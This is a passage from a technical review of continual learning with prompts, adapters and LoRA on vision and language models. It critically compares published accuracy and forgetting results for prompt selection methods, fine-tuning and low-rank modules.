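In 2024, Thede and colleagues argued that selection methods work because their selection fails. To measure how similar the prompts selected for different test images are, they computed the cosine similarity between each image's prompt and the average of all the selected prompts, then averaged the results and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that every image gets the same prompt. Before training, the scores were below 30.

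They then fine-tuned a copy of the backbone on all the tasks at once and used its features as selection queries, which made images from different tasks and classes much easier to tell apart. A real continual learner couldn't do this because it has no access to future tasks, but the experiment tests whether better selection would help. For L2P, they also tried removing selection and giving every image the same prompt.

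| Method and selector | CIFAR-100, prompt similarity | CIFAR-100, accuracy | ImageNet-R, prompt similarity | ImageNet-R, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 96.9 | 85.02 | 92.7 | 68.43 |
| L2P, better selector | 93.2 | 84.92 | 92.2 | 67.46 |
| L2P, no selection | 100 | 86.47 | 100 | 69.36 |
| DualPrompt | 93.3 | 84.21 | 95.7 | 68.06 |
| DualPrompt, better selector | 91.7 | 84.40 | 95.3 | 67.78 |
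| CODA-Prompt | 99.8 | 86.17 | 80.5 | 70.77 |
| CODA-Prompt, better selector | 91.5 | 79.79 | 71.8 | 66.28 |

All three methods gave different images nearly the same prompt on CIFAR-100, and the better selector usually lowered accuracy. Removing prompt selection improved L2P's accuracy. When Thede and colleagues deleted a random 30% of L2P's learned prompts, its accuracy fell only from 85.02% to 84.71%.

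They think training pushes these methods towards a single shared prompt, which trains on all the tasks and stays general. A sharper selector specializes each prompt more narrowly, and the prompts then overfit to the latest task and overwrite what earlier tasks stored. They report that forgetting increased as a result. If they are right, the selection mechanism adds parameters and a second pass through the backbone without working as its designers intended.

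The evidence that the prompts are nearly identical is strong, though the scores slightly overstate their similarity because they compare each prompt with the average. If two prompts each have a similarity of 0.93 to the average and otherwise differ in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is about $0.93^2$, or 0.86. The scores are still far above their starting level.

The claim that better selection hurts is less well supported. It rests on CODA-Prompt, which lost 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.5 on ImageNet-R. L2P and DualPrompt changed by at most one point, less than the variation between runs. The better selector also barely separated their prompts, so the experiment shows little about how these two methods would perform if different images got different prompts. Thede and colleagues don't report how often either selector found the right prompt.

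Part of CODA-Prompt's drop could also come from the classifier. Prompts that differ more between tasks also make the features differ more, and a masked classifier never learns to compare scores across tasks. None of the runs in the table re-balanced the classifier. Repeating the CODA-Prompt test with re-balancing would show whether the sharper selector still loses six points.

HiDe-Prompt is harder to explain with the collapse account. In the same study, without re-balancing, it scored 75.8% on ImageNet-R, five points above CODA-Prompt, with a prompt similarity of 93.6. Its prompts are similar partly because each starts as a copy of the last and mixes in the earlier ones. So similar prompts can still be useful as separate prompts, at least on ImageNet-R. On CIFAR-100, HiDe-Prompt scored 85.3%, no better than L2P without selection.

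### The case for selection

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for selection in HiDe-PET. The loss they analyse is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If a model gives the right task a probability of 0.8 and the right class within it 0.9, the product is 0.72, and the losses add up: 0.22 for the task plus 0.11 for the class makes 0.33. They prove that if the average loss is at most $\delta$ for predicting the class within a task, $\epsilon$ for inferring the task and $\eta$ for choosing among all classes, the overall loss is at most

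$$\max(\delta+\epsilon,\ \eta)$$

Doing well on all three is therefore enough for good continual learning. They also prove the converse, that if a model has a low overall loss, good predictors exist for all three.

Any model that classifies well over all the classes infers the task at least as well, but this does not show that it needs separate prompts or an explicit selector. Suppose a model with one shared prompt gives "Persian cat" a probability of 0.7 and the other classes of the same task a total of 0.1. The task then has a probability of 0.8, so the model has inferred the task without choosing a prompt.

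The experiments in HiDe-PET are more direct. The table shows final accuracy as Wang and colleagues add one component at a time, using prefix tuning on a backbone pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images.

| Components | ImageNet-R | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts only | 69.77 | 46.08 |
| New prompts build on earlier ones | 73.01 | 48.23 |
| The same, with better task inference | 75.68 | 52.89 |
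| The same, with a re-balanced classifier instead | 78.06 | 61.38 |
| Both | 78.93 | 68.73 |

Better task inference helps in every comparison. On Cars it adds 4.7 points before re-balancing and 7.4 after, so choosing the prompt accurately helps more there once the scores of different tasks are comparable. On ImageNet-R it adds 2.7 points before re-balancing and only 0.9 after. Re-balancing adds more than task inference on both image sets.

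Even this method doesn't need to choose the right prompt every time. On ImageNet-R it identified the right task for 77.2% of images and classified 78.9% correctly, so some images got the right label with the wrong prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that prompts are less sensitive to wrong choices than adapters or LoRA because prompts adapt less to each task.

CPrompt, proposed by Gao and colleagues, combines better prompt selection with training that makes classifiers more tolerant of wrongly chosen prompts. It addresses a mismatch in which each classifier is trained only on features made with its own task's prompt, but at test time also receives features made with other tasks' prompts. CPrompt therefore trains the new task's classifier with a prompt drawn at random from the $t$ prompts so far, including the new one, and keeps the old prompts frozen. Because the new prompt is drawn only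 once in $t$ times, it would get too little training this way, so CPrompt also trains it on every image using a temporary extra classifier.

CPrompt also deals with the opposite mismatch, in which old classifiers were never trained on the new task's images. Gao and colleagues observed that old classifiers tended to give new images higher scores than the new classifier did. While training the new prompt, CPrompt adds a penalty whenever an old classifier's highest score is too close to the new classifier's. The penalty flattens the old classifier's scores so that no old class stands out.

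On ten-task Cars, the method without any of these parts scored 61.96%. Added separately, one key per class raised accuracy to 63.66%, the penalty on old classifiers raised it to 62.52%, and training with random prompts raised it to 65.18%. All the parts together reached 66.77%. Training with random prompts also raised accuracy from 48.8% to 59.8% in the test where every image from tasks 2 to 10 got the first task's prompt.

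Gao and colleagues expect more accurate prompt selection to improve continual learning significantly, but their results support a weaker claim. Supplying the right prompt raised the full method's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.1%, but training the classifier to handle wrong prompts gained almost twice as much as doubling the number of right ones. On ImageNet-R, where prompts matter less, using one key per class added only 0.6 points.

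### Selection in online learning

In all these experiments, training uses known task boundaries and can go through each task's images many times. In online learning without task boundaries, images arrive in small groups, each image appears only once, and the mixture of classes shifts gradually. L2P's key-based selection suits this setting because it doesn't require task labels, even in training.

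Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, tested whether prompt selection works on a stream of five blurred tasks made from CIFAR-100. Half the classes appeared in one task only, and a tenth of the images from the remaining classes were scattered across tasks. When they counted which prompts L2P chose for each class after ordinary training in separate tasks, they found that images of the same class got different prompts and that no prompt served particular classes. MISA, until then the strongest method for blurred streams, separated classes slightly better but rarely or never used some of its prompts.

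They then compared three versions of one model. All of them had a shared prompt in the first two layers and differed only in the next three.

| Prompts in layers 3 to 5 | Trained parameters | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten per layer, chosen by selection keys | 560,000 | 82.12% |
| Ten per layer, chosen at random | 553,000 | 81.85% |
| One per layer | 138,000 | 82.38% |

The three accuracies differ by about half a point, and each varies by nearly two points between runs. Choosing prompts with trained keys did no better than choosing them at random, and a single prompt matched both with a quarter of the parameters.

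Random selection does little harm if each image gets a random prompt in training as well as at test time. Every prompt then trains on a random tenth of all the images, so the ten prompts become similar copies of one shared prompt, and it hardly matters which one an image gets. The experiment shows that this kind of selection adds nothing, but a selector that reliably finds the right prompt remains untested. Without task boundaries, it is also unclear which prompt is the right one.

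The image sets also limit the conclusion. Wang and colleagues note in HiDe-PET that most benchmarks make tasks by splitting one image set at random, so the tasks have no real structure. A prompt that helps with one random group of everyday objects will probably help with the next. Choosing the right prompt would matter more if tasks needed conflicting prompts, such as reading medical scans and then sorting sketches. The results on Cars also suggest this, since the choice of prompt mattered more when classes were closely related.

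Park and colleagues' method, SinglePrompt, drops prompt selection and changes the classifier instead. They noticed that classes learned early in the stream had shorter weight vectors than later classes, which lowers the old classes' scores. SinglePrompt removes the effect of length by scoring each class by the cosine similarity between the feature and the class's weight vector. With the same shared prompt in five layers, this raised final accuracy from 82.37% to 87.53% and cut forgetting from 10.8 to 5.9 points. The method also masks classes missing from the current group of images. Without that mask, accuracy fell to 51.81%, a far larger loss than any change to prompt selection caused.

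## Comparisons with full fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA on images

Prompts are one kind of small module that can adapt a frozen backbone. A method like L2P could keep a pool of LoRA corrections instead of a pool of prompts. Experiments on images give conflicting results about which kind of module works best in a sequence of tasks, partly because they also differ in the classifier, the backbone, the learning rate and the number of trained parameters.

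### Settings that change the result

Results for the same baseline can differ by almost 40 points between papers. *A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, the 2023 paper that introduced LAE, reported a final accuracy of 77.6% for sequential full fine-tuning on ten-task CIFAR-100. *Choice of PEFT Technique in Continual Learning* (Wistuba, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2024) reported 38.1%. Both used a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet.

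Differences in how the classifier was trained probably explain most of this gap. In the 2023 experiment, training masked the scores of earlier classes. Wistuba and colleagues describe such masking for methods with a shared classifier, but not for the full fine-tuning baseline. A prompt method's apparent advantage therefore depends on the baseline. L2P beat full fine-tuning by 5 points in the 2023 experiment and by 41 in the 2024 one, although L2P's own accuracy was lower in 2024 (79.4% against 82.6%).

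Accuracy also depends on the statistics stored for each class. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of re-balancing HiDe-PET's classifier, using prefixes on Cars. Storing about eight typical features per class gave the 68.7% reported earlier. Storing a full covariance matrix for each class, which records how every pair of feature dimensions varies together, raised it to 73.1%. Each matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, so the 196 classes of Cars need about 116 million numbers. That is more than the backbone's 86 million weights, but a comparison that counts only trained parameters leaves it out.

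The pre-trained weights matter even more. Wang and colleagues ran L2P on ImageNet-R with the same backbone pre-trained in three ways. Accuracy was 71.3% after pre-training that included labelled ImageNet images and 61.3% after iBOT, a method that learns from images without labels. It was 48.0% when the pre-training data left out 389 classes similar to those in the later tasks. Much of the accuracy in the usual test setup may therefore come from classes the backbone has already seen.

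### Training every weight

Full fine-tuning has the most freedom to learn a new task and to overwrite an old one. In the LAE experiments, it scored 14 points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and 39 points below on ImageNet-R. A single shared prefix, with the same masked classifier and no other protection against forgetting, scored higher than full fine-tuning by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 29 on ImageNet-R.

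Prompts do not always beat full fine-tuning. Wistuba and colleagues also tested DomainNet, which has 345 classes drawn in six styles, with each style as one task. Full fine-tuning reached 53.3% accuracy and L2P reached 47.9%. Adding elastic weight consolidation, an older remedy for forgetting, lowered the accuracy of full fine-tuning on three of the four image sets they used.

SLCA (2023) trains the whole backbone at a reduced learning rate, then re-balances the classifier using a covariance matrix for each class. The reduced rate limits how far the features of old images can move during each task. Wang and colleagues left SLCA out of their main comparison because it adds about as many parameters as the backbone has.

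They tested the slow learning rate on small shared modules. With adapters on Cars, a slow rate from the first task onwards gave 56.2%, a normal rate on the first task followed by freezing the adapter gave 63.5%, and a normal rate followed by a slow one gave 64.9%. On ImageNet-R the same three schedules gave 76.0%, 76.3% and 78.5%. A rate slow enough to protect old tasks can thus stop a model from adapting to the images, at least with a small module. Full fine-tuning changes 86 million weights at once, so a slow rate may restrict it less.

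### Modules that change at different speeds

The LAE experiments tested three kinds of module in the first five layers of the same ViT-B/16. The table shows final accuracy in percent, averaged over three class orders, first with only a masked classifier as protection against forgetting and then with LAE.

| What is trained | CIFAR-100, no protection | CIFAR-100, LAE | ImageNet-R, no protection | ImageNet-R, LAE |
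|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, length 20 | 84.44 | 85.25 | 68.99 | 72.05 |
| Adapter, $r=10$ | 81.76 | 85.33 | 57.08 | 72.45 |
| LoRA, $r=10$ | 82.55 | 85.37 | 57.62 | 71.83 |
| All weights | 77.61 | | 40.42 | |
| All weights, joint training | 92.00 | | 79.69 | |

Without protection, the prefix looks much safer than the other two modules, with a lead of more than 11 points on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy there also depends less on the order of the classes, varying by 1.0 point between orders compared with 3.7 for the adapter. With LAE, the three modules finish within a point of each other on both image sets.

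Besides using the moving average described earlier, LAE changes when and how fast each module learns. It trains only the new classifier weights for the first 3 of 5 passes through a CIFAR-100 task, or the first 30 of 50 on ImageNet-R, and then trains the module too. The delay probably helps because the new classifier weights start out uninformative, so the early errors are large and would change the module a lot for little benefit.

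For an adapter on ImageNet-R, this change in learning alone raised accuracy from 57.1% to 70.3%. The full LAE method reached 72.5%, so most of the gain came from training the module more gently. The prefix needed the opposite adjustment, so LAE multiplies the prefix's small gradients by $1/\lambda$ and adds two trained scaling factors. Together, these changes raised the prefix's accuracy from 69.2% to 72.1%.

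The prefix's lead in the unprotected runs therefore came largely from its slow learning. An adapter given a gentler start caught up with it, so these runs do not show that attention-based modules are inherently more stable. The LAE experiments include no forgetting scores, so it is unclear how much of each module's loss came from forgetting and how much from poor learning.

### Replacing prompts with LoRA

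Wistuba and colleagues asked whether L2P and S-Prompts need prompts. They kept the rest of each method and replaced every prompt with a LoRA correction of rank 1, the smallest possible. L2P then has a pool of ten LoRA corrections. The model picks five for each image by their selection keys and adds them together. S-Prompts gets one LoRA correction and one classifier per task.

The experiments used two sequences in which the classes stay fixed and the images change, CORe50 (50 everyday objects) and DomainNet, and two that add new classes, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

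| Method | CORe50 | DomainNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P with prompts | 90.34 | 47.91 | 79.42 | 81.46 |
| L2P with LoRA | 95.75 | 57.87 | 84.52 | 85.59 |
| S-Prompts with prompts | 78.04 | 64.56 | 72.42 | 63.38 |
| S-Prompts with LoRA | 85.23 | 70.17 | 73.07 | 66.04 |
| Joint training, prompts | 91.88 | 67.38 | 85.27 | 79.38 |
| Joint training, LoRA | 95.92 | 72.53 | 92.22 | 89.36 |
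| Joint training, all weights | 91.55 | 72.07 | 92.43 | 91.06 |

LoRA scores higher in all eight direct comparisons. It also scores 4 to 10 points higher under joint training, where forgetting cannot occur because training is not sequential. A large part of LoRA's advantage must therefore come from fitting the images better.

Comparing each version of L2P with joint training of the same module does not show that LoRA protects old tasks better than prompts. On CIFAR-100, the LoRA version finished 7.7 points below its joint score and the prompt version 5.9 points below. On DomainNet, LoRA had the smaller gap, at 14.7 points against 19.5 for prompts. On Tiny ImageNet, L2P with prompts scored 2 points above joint prompt tuning, so that joint score was not the highest a prompt method could reach.

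Replacing prompts with LoRA in L2P also meant changing the optimiser. AdamW gave very poor results with the LoRA version, so Wistuba and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead. The prompts in these methods enter only at the input, whereas many later methods train prefixes in several layers. Wistuba and colleagues conclude that there is no practical reason to prefer prompt tuning over LoRA. Their accuracy results support this for input prompts, but the prompt versions processed more images per second when the prompts were few and short.

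LoRA also depended more on choosing the right module for each image when new classes arrived. Accuracy rose by 5 points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet when the feature extractor that makes this choice was trained on the first task.

### Equal sizes on different backbones

The HiDe-PET experiments come closer to a fair test. Wang and colleagues gave prefixes, adapters and LoRA the same number of trained parameters, about 0.073 million per task, in the same five layers. They also used the same task inference, classifier re-balancing and number of passes through the data for all three. The table gives final accuracy in percent after ten tasks. DINOv2, like iBOT, is a method of pre-training without labels, but it uses more data.

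| Pre-training and image set | Prefix | LoRA | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, CIFAR-100 | 91.11 | 91.21 | 91.23 |
| With labels, ImageNet-R | 78.93 | 79.32 | 78.65 |
| With labels, CUB-200 | 87.95 | 88.76 | 88.49 |
| With labels, Cars | 68.73 | 69.65 | 70.98 |
| iBOT, CIFAR-100 | 88.13 | 89.72 | 89.46 |
| iBOT, ImageNet-R | 70.57 | 74.46 | 74.25 |
| iBOT, CUB-200 | 70.72 | 76.10 | 75.17 |
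| iBOT, Cars | 63.98 | 67.73 | 69.62 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet-R | 85.68 | 86.26 | 86.03 |
| DINOv2, Cars | 85.65 | 85.53 | 83.48 |

With the label-trained backbone, the choice of module changes accuracy by less than a point on three of the four image sets and by 2 points on Cars. With iBOT, the prefix is less accurate than the other modules, by as much as 5 points on CUB-200. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of prompts, which add tokens but don't change the network's calculations. They say the weakness grows with label-free pre-training and closely related classes. Their DINOv2 results fit this explanation poorly, because DINOv2 is also pre-trained without labels, yet the prefix matches LoRA on Cars and is ahead of the adapter.

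The gap between LoRA and the prefix depends partly on the rest of the method. On ImageNet-R with the label-trained backbone, LoRA led by 4.8 points (74.5% against 69.8%) when the method used only separate modules for each task. Adding HiDe-PET's other parts reduced the lead to 0.4 points. With the iBOT backbone, adding them increased the lead from 3.3 to 3.9 points.

Matching the modules' adaptation speeds does not always close the accuracy gap between them. When Wang and colleagues re-ran LAE on Cars with the backbone pretrained with labels, it scored 42.8% with a prefix, 50.9% with LoRA and 55.2% with adapters. The near-equal scores in the original LAE experiments came from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, whose classes are easier to tell apart.

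Giving different modules equal protection is even harder. Qiao and colleagues apply one projection rule to prompts, prefixes, adapters and LoRA, but the rule restricts them unequally. In LoRA, an update to $W_{\text{up}}$ must have no effect on old inputs after $W_{\text{down}}$ has reduced them to $r$ numbers. With $r=10$, ten linearly independent reduced inputs span the whole space, so an exact rule would stop $W_{\text{up}}$ from changing at all. For a prefix, the rule does not address the aggregation condition. A difference in forgetting between a projected LoRA correction and a projected prefix would therefore reflect the strength of the protection as well as the kind of module.

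### One trained token

Zhou and colleagues expect a single prompt trained on one task after another to overwrite what earlier tasks needed. Thede and colleagues tested how much this matters with OnlyPrompt, a baseline that uses a shared prompt at the input. Its smallest version has one token of 768 numbers.

The table gives average final accuracy over the nine image sets introduced earlier, from CIFAR-100 to Caltech-256. Only the methods in the last two rows re-balance the classifier.

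| Method | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Nearest class mean on unprompted features | 62.6 |
| Linear classifier on unprompted features | 66.0 |
| LAE with adapters | 67.1 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 69.3 |
| OnlyPrompt, one token | 69.4 |
| OnlyPrompt, five tokens | 70.5 |
| OnlyPrompt, five tokens, re-balanced | 70.6 |
| HiDe-Prompt, re-balanced | 72.9 |

One trained token beats the LAE adapter ensemble by 2.3 points and the prompt-pool methods by more than 3, and it matches HiDe-Prompt. But it beats using no prompt by only 3.4 points, so the frozen backbone accounts for most of the performance in every row.

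The ranking depends on the classifier. With re-balancing, HiDe-Prompt overtakes OnlyPrompt and leads by 2.3 points. OnlyPrompt's results are strong evidence that elaborate prompt methods gained little under the usual training, but they don't show that no prompt method can do better than one token.

Thede and colleagues then varied the number of trained parameters over more than four orders of magnitude and found that forgetting rose with prompt size. They conclude that small modules work well in continual learning mainly because of their size, and less because of their particular design. A small module can't adapt far, which limits how much it can forget.

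The unprotected runs in the LAE experiments weakly support the same conclusion. Halving the size of an adapter raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 57.1% to 61.6%, and halving the rank of LoRA raised it from 57.6% to 60.8%. Both gains are about as large as the variation between class orders. With LAE's gentler training, the adapter scored 72.5% at the larger size and 72.7% at the smaller, so size made no real difference once the module changed more slowly.

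### Low-rank methods in 2026

More recent results contradict the idea that training fewer parameters always means less forgetting. *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Ahmad, Zheng and Cao, 2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA and three related methods. The experiments train vision transformers on four tasks from different fields: bird species, land use in satellite images, natural scenes and sports. They do not include prompt-based methods.

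The three methods related to LoRA differ in which weight updates they allow. PiSSA trains only the main components of the pre-trained weights. LoRETTA builds its update from a chain of very small factors. WeGeFT keeps its update within directions that the pre-trained weights already use and shares parameters between layers. The table gives forgetting in points and final accuracy in percent.

| Method | Trained parameters, ViT-Base | Forgetting, ViT-Base | Final accuracy, ViT-Base | Forgetting, ViT-Large | Final accuracy, ViT-Large |
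|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.8 million | 7.4 | 92.70 | 6.9 | 93.20 |
| LoRA, $r=8$ | 313,000 | 14.9 | 86.79 | 2.3 | 96.65 |
| PiSSA, $r=8$ | 313,000 | 20.9 | 81.25 | 23.4 | 80.72 |
| LoRETTA | 57,000 | 7.2 | 92.65 | 3.4 | 95.52 |
| WeGeFT | 54,000 | 7.5 | 92.30 | 2.9 | 95.97 |

On ViT-Base, LoRA trains less than 0.5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but forgets twice as much. On ViT-Large, LoRA forgets a third as much as full fine-tuning. PiSSA trains the same number of parameters as LoRA but forgets ten times as much on ViT-Large. In these results, neither the number of trained parameters nor whether a method is low-rank predicts how much it forgets.

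Ahmad and colleagues also found that raising LoRA's rank steadily reduced forgetting. They argue that a low rank forces different tasks to share a few directions, where their updates interfere, while full fine-tuning can keep them separate. This argument does not explain why rank 8 was poor in the smaller model and excellent in the larger one.

Ahmad and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method by its accuracy throughout the sequence. The rates ranged from 0.0001 for full fine-tuning and PiSSA, through 0.001 for LoRA and WeGeFT, to 0.01 for LoRETTA. Tuning each rate separately is fairer than using one rate for all, but it means that the table compares tuned combinations of module and learning rate. The learning rate can't alone explain the results, because LoRETTA had the highest rate and forgot little, while PiSSA had one of the lowest and forgot the most.

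The findings that forgetting rises with prompt size and falls with LoRA rank may both be correct. Thede and colleagues split each image set into groups of classes, while Ahmad and colleagues moved between unrelated subjects, where updates may interfere with each other more. The studies also covered different parameter ranges, and the largest prompt Thede and colleagues tested had 153,600 parameters, about half as many as LoRA at rank 8.

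### Forgetting less by learning less

A method can score well on forgetting because it learned little in the first place. As given earlier, final accuracy is $A_T=L-\frac{T-1}{T}F$, where $L$ is the average accuracy on each task just after training on it and $F$ is forgetting. A method with low $F$ can therefore still have low final accuracy if $L$ is low.

A method can forget less than another and still finish with lower average accuracy. Suppose two hypothetical methods each learn ten tasks in sequence. The first averages 95% accuracy on each task just after learning it, then loses an average of 8 points on the first nine, so it finishes at 95 − 0.9 × 8 = 87.8%. The second averages 86% and loses only 2 points, so it finishes at 84.2%.

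Wang and colleagues found that adding shared parameters to HiDe-PET, on the backbone whose pre-training left out similar classes, increased forgetting by 2.2 points on average. But it also raised accuracy on newly learned tasks by 9.6 points and final accuracy by 6.8 points, so anyone choosing a method by its forgetting score would have rejected the improvement.

For the 2026 results, the formula shows that adding three quarters of a method's forgetting to its final accuracy gives the average of its best accuracies on the four tasks. On ViT-Base this average is 98.3% for full fine-tuning, 98.0% for LoRA and 96.9% for PiSSA. On ViT-Large all five methods lie between 98.1% and 98.4%. The methods learned the tasks almost equally well, so weak learning does not explain the large differences in forgetting.

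In class-incremental learning, $L$ can mislead because it depends on the classifier as well as the features. A bias towards recent classes makes both $L$ and $F$ too high, even if the features have not changed.

Accuracy within a task, which Thede and colleagues use to measure adaptation, avoids this problem. A test that separates learning from forgetting could run as follows:

1. Measure each task's within-task accuracy just after training and subtract the score of a classifier on the unprompted features. The result is what the module learned.
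2. Measure within-task accuracy again after the last task. The drop is forgetting that the growing number of classes cannot explain.
3. Repeat both measurements at several learning rates and module sizes, and compare methods at settings where they learned equally much.

The third step can change which method seems to forget less. For example, if LoRA gains 10 points over the unprompted features and later loses 4, while a prompt gains 5 and loses 2, the prompt appears to forget less. But if a lower learning rate reduces LoRA's gain to 5 points and its loss to 1, LoRA forgets less than the prompt for the same amount learned. The comparisons above mostly report one setting per method, so they can't show which module forgets least for a given amount of learning.

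Because within-task accuracy hides confusion between tasks, a full account would give it together with final accuracy over all the classes.

### Why published figures for one method differ

Four papers report results for the same older prompt methods on ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, all with a ViT-B/16. The final accuracy of a given method differs between papers by more than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

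| Source | L2P | DualPrompt | CODA-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning* | 63.9 | 69.0 | |
| Thede and colleagues | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 69.3 | 71.5 | 74.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 71.3 | 71.7 | 75.1 |

L2P's scores span 7 points, and the pre-trained weights are one likely cause. The LAE experiments started from ImageNet-21k weights, while Wang and colleagues used weights trained further on labelled ImageNet images. The LAE experiments also kept the learning rate at 0.005, while Wang and colleagues started at 0.001 and decayed it towards zero. They attribute some of the gaps between the results in HiDe-PET and those in their earlier paper to slight differences in weights and training.

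Methods with the same name can differ in size. Thede and colleagues used a small variant of CODA-Prompt, which may be why their score is about 4 points below the other two.

Forgetting scores are even less comparable than accuracies. The LAE experiments and Wistuba and colleagues report none, and the papers that do report them define them differently. Measuring the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy or from its accuracy just after training usually gives similar results in class-incremental learning, because new classes rarely make an old task easier. Other choices matter far more. For example, if a task falls from 90% to 81% over nine later tasks, its total forgetting is 9 points, but its average forgetting per later task is 1 point.

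Whether the model receives the task's identity can even change the sign, as it did for Huang and colleagues' shared prefix on ImageNet-R.

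## Comparisons in language models

The image experiments focused almost entirely on the loss of earlier tasks and seldom measured the loss of pre-trained abilities such as writing Thai or doing arithmetic. Text experiments measure both, but rarely in the same study, and a method can prevent one kind of loss well and the other badly.

### Stacking frozen prompts

Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Prompts*, gave each text task its own prompt and let later tasks build on the earlier ones. The method works as follows:

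1. On the first task, train a prompt $P_1$ in front of the text, with the language model frozen.
2. Freeze $P_1$.
3. For each later task $k$, put a new prompt in front of all the earlier ones, so that the model receives $[P_k,\dots,P_1,x]$, and train only $P_k$.
4. At test time, give each input from task $k$ the same row of prompts, leaving out those of later tasks.

After fifteen tasks, an input from task 3 still gets the same three prompts, so forgetting is zero, as with any frozen prompt for a named task. The method needs the task's name so that it can leave out the later prompts, which would receive some of the attention weight and change the output. In a model without a causal mask, they would also change the hidden states at the first three prompts' positions.

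The main experiment used fifteen text-classification tasks in three orders. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average test score over all the tasks after training on the last one. BERT is another Google language model, released in 2018, a year before T5.

| Training | T5-large, 20 examples per class | T5-large, 1,000 per class | BERT-base, 1,000 per class |
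|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning in sequence | 9.7 | 7.4 | 41.7 |
| One shared prompt in sequence | 17.4 | 10.9 | 59.5 |
| A separate fine-tuned model per task | 68.2 | 78.1 | 63.1 |
| A separate prompt per task | 69.8 | 77.0 | 67.2 |
| Progressive Prompts | 76.2 | 79.5 | 69.3 |
| Joint training | 70.7 | 76.3 | 69.9 |

The T5 scores in the top two rows are far below what guessing would give, because most of the tasks have only two or three possible answers. T5 writes its answer as a word, so after learning to name topics it probably answers an old true-or-false question with a topic. A model that got everything right on the last task and everything wrong on the other fourteen would average 6.7.

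T5's weights and output layer stayed frozen with the shared prompt, so the prompt alone caused the collapse to 10.9. The scores for the three separate orders average 8.3, which differs from the reported figure but doesn't affect the conclusion. The shared prompt had 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.3, which is 300 times the rate at which Huang and colleagues' image prefix hardly changed. The rates are not strictly comparable because the two models' vectors differ in scale.

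The results with BERT are more favourable to prompts. Each task had its own classifier, so the model could not answer with another task's labels. The shared prompt finished 7.7 points below separate prompts, while sequential full fine-tuning finished 21.4 points below separately tuned models. Prompts also learned the tasks at least as well as full fine-tuning (67.2 against 63.1), so learning less does not explain their smaller loss. This comparison assumes the full fine-tuning runs also had a classifier per task.

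Progressive Prompts beats separate prompts because later tasks reuse earlier prompts. The gain on T5 was 6.4 points with 20 examples per class and 2.5 points with 1,000. Razdaibiedina and colleagues found that the prompt for one set of film reviews attended most to the prompt for another. They also compared a single 100-token prompt with two 50-token prompts, the first trained on a related task. With five examples per class, the pair scored 68.2 on average and the single prompt 57.5. With all the data, the scores were 81.2 and 80.3.

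On T5, the method also beat joint training, which should be the upper bound. Joint training may have been a weak baseline, because memory limits forced it to use batches of two examples instead of eight. Razdaibiedina and colleagues left adapters out of the comparison because an earlier paper had found that LFPT5, a prompt method that also replays generated examples, did better than an adapter-based method.

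### Choosing without the task's name

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Language Model with Generalized Continual Learning*, built a system that doesn't need the task's name. A frozen sentence encoder turns each text into a query. The system finds the stored keys closest to the query and averages the LoRA-style weight changes saved under them, counting closer keys more heavily.

They tested it with BERT on five text-classification tasks, then replaced the stored weight changes with adapters and with prompts. Over three task orders, final accuracy was 79.0% with weight changes, 70.9% with adapters and 53.3% with prompts. In earlier work, sequential full fine-tuning without retrieval averaged 23.1% on the same orders.

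The low score for prompts needs careful interpretation, because BERT can learn these tasks well with prompts. Progressive Prompts reached 77.9% on the same benchmark when it was given each task's name. Most of the 25-point gap must therefore come from how the system chose, mixed or trained the prompts. Averaging may be part of the problem. In a linear layer, averaging two weight changes averages their effects, but prompts pass through a softmax, so averaging two of them can produce an effect unlike that of either.

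*SAPT* (2024) reached a similar ranking with a different selection mechanism. The paper tests its method with prompts and with LoRA on the same two task sequences. Both versions kept picking suitable modules as the sequence grew. The prompt version did so slightly more clearly, but the LoRA version had better overall scores. The paper suggests that LoRA learns each task better.

### LoRA and the frozen-backbone explanation

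In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (March 2026), Pandey attributes much of LoRA's resistance to forgetting to the frozen backbone. Pandey trained BERT on four yes-or-no tasks in a row: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Over five runs, average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA at rank 8, but full fine-tuning finished with higher accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%).

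By the earlier formula, average accuracy just after learning each task was 79.4% for full fine-tuning and 60.0% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would score about 60% on these four tasks, so LoRA may have learned almost nothing and therefore had little to forget. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, a fiftieth of the rate that Ahmad and colleagues chose for LoRA on images.

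A longer run with six tasks suggests the same thing. LoRA's accuracy at judging whether two sentences have the same meaning fell by 36 to 38 points after training on later tasks. About 68% of the sentence pairs in that test have the same meaning, so a model that switched from always answering "same" to always answering "different" would lose about 37 points.

To find out what protects old tasks, Pandey froze different parts of BERT and trained the rest:

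| What training could change | Share of weights frozen | Forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers and classifier | 86.5% | 14.8 |
| Last layer and classifier | 93.0% | 13.2 |
| Last layer without its attention, and classifier | 95.1% | 5.2 |
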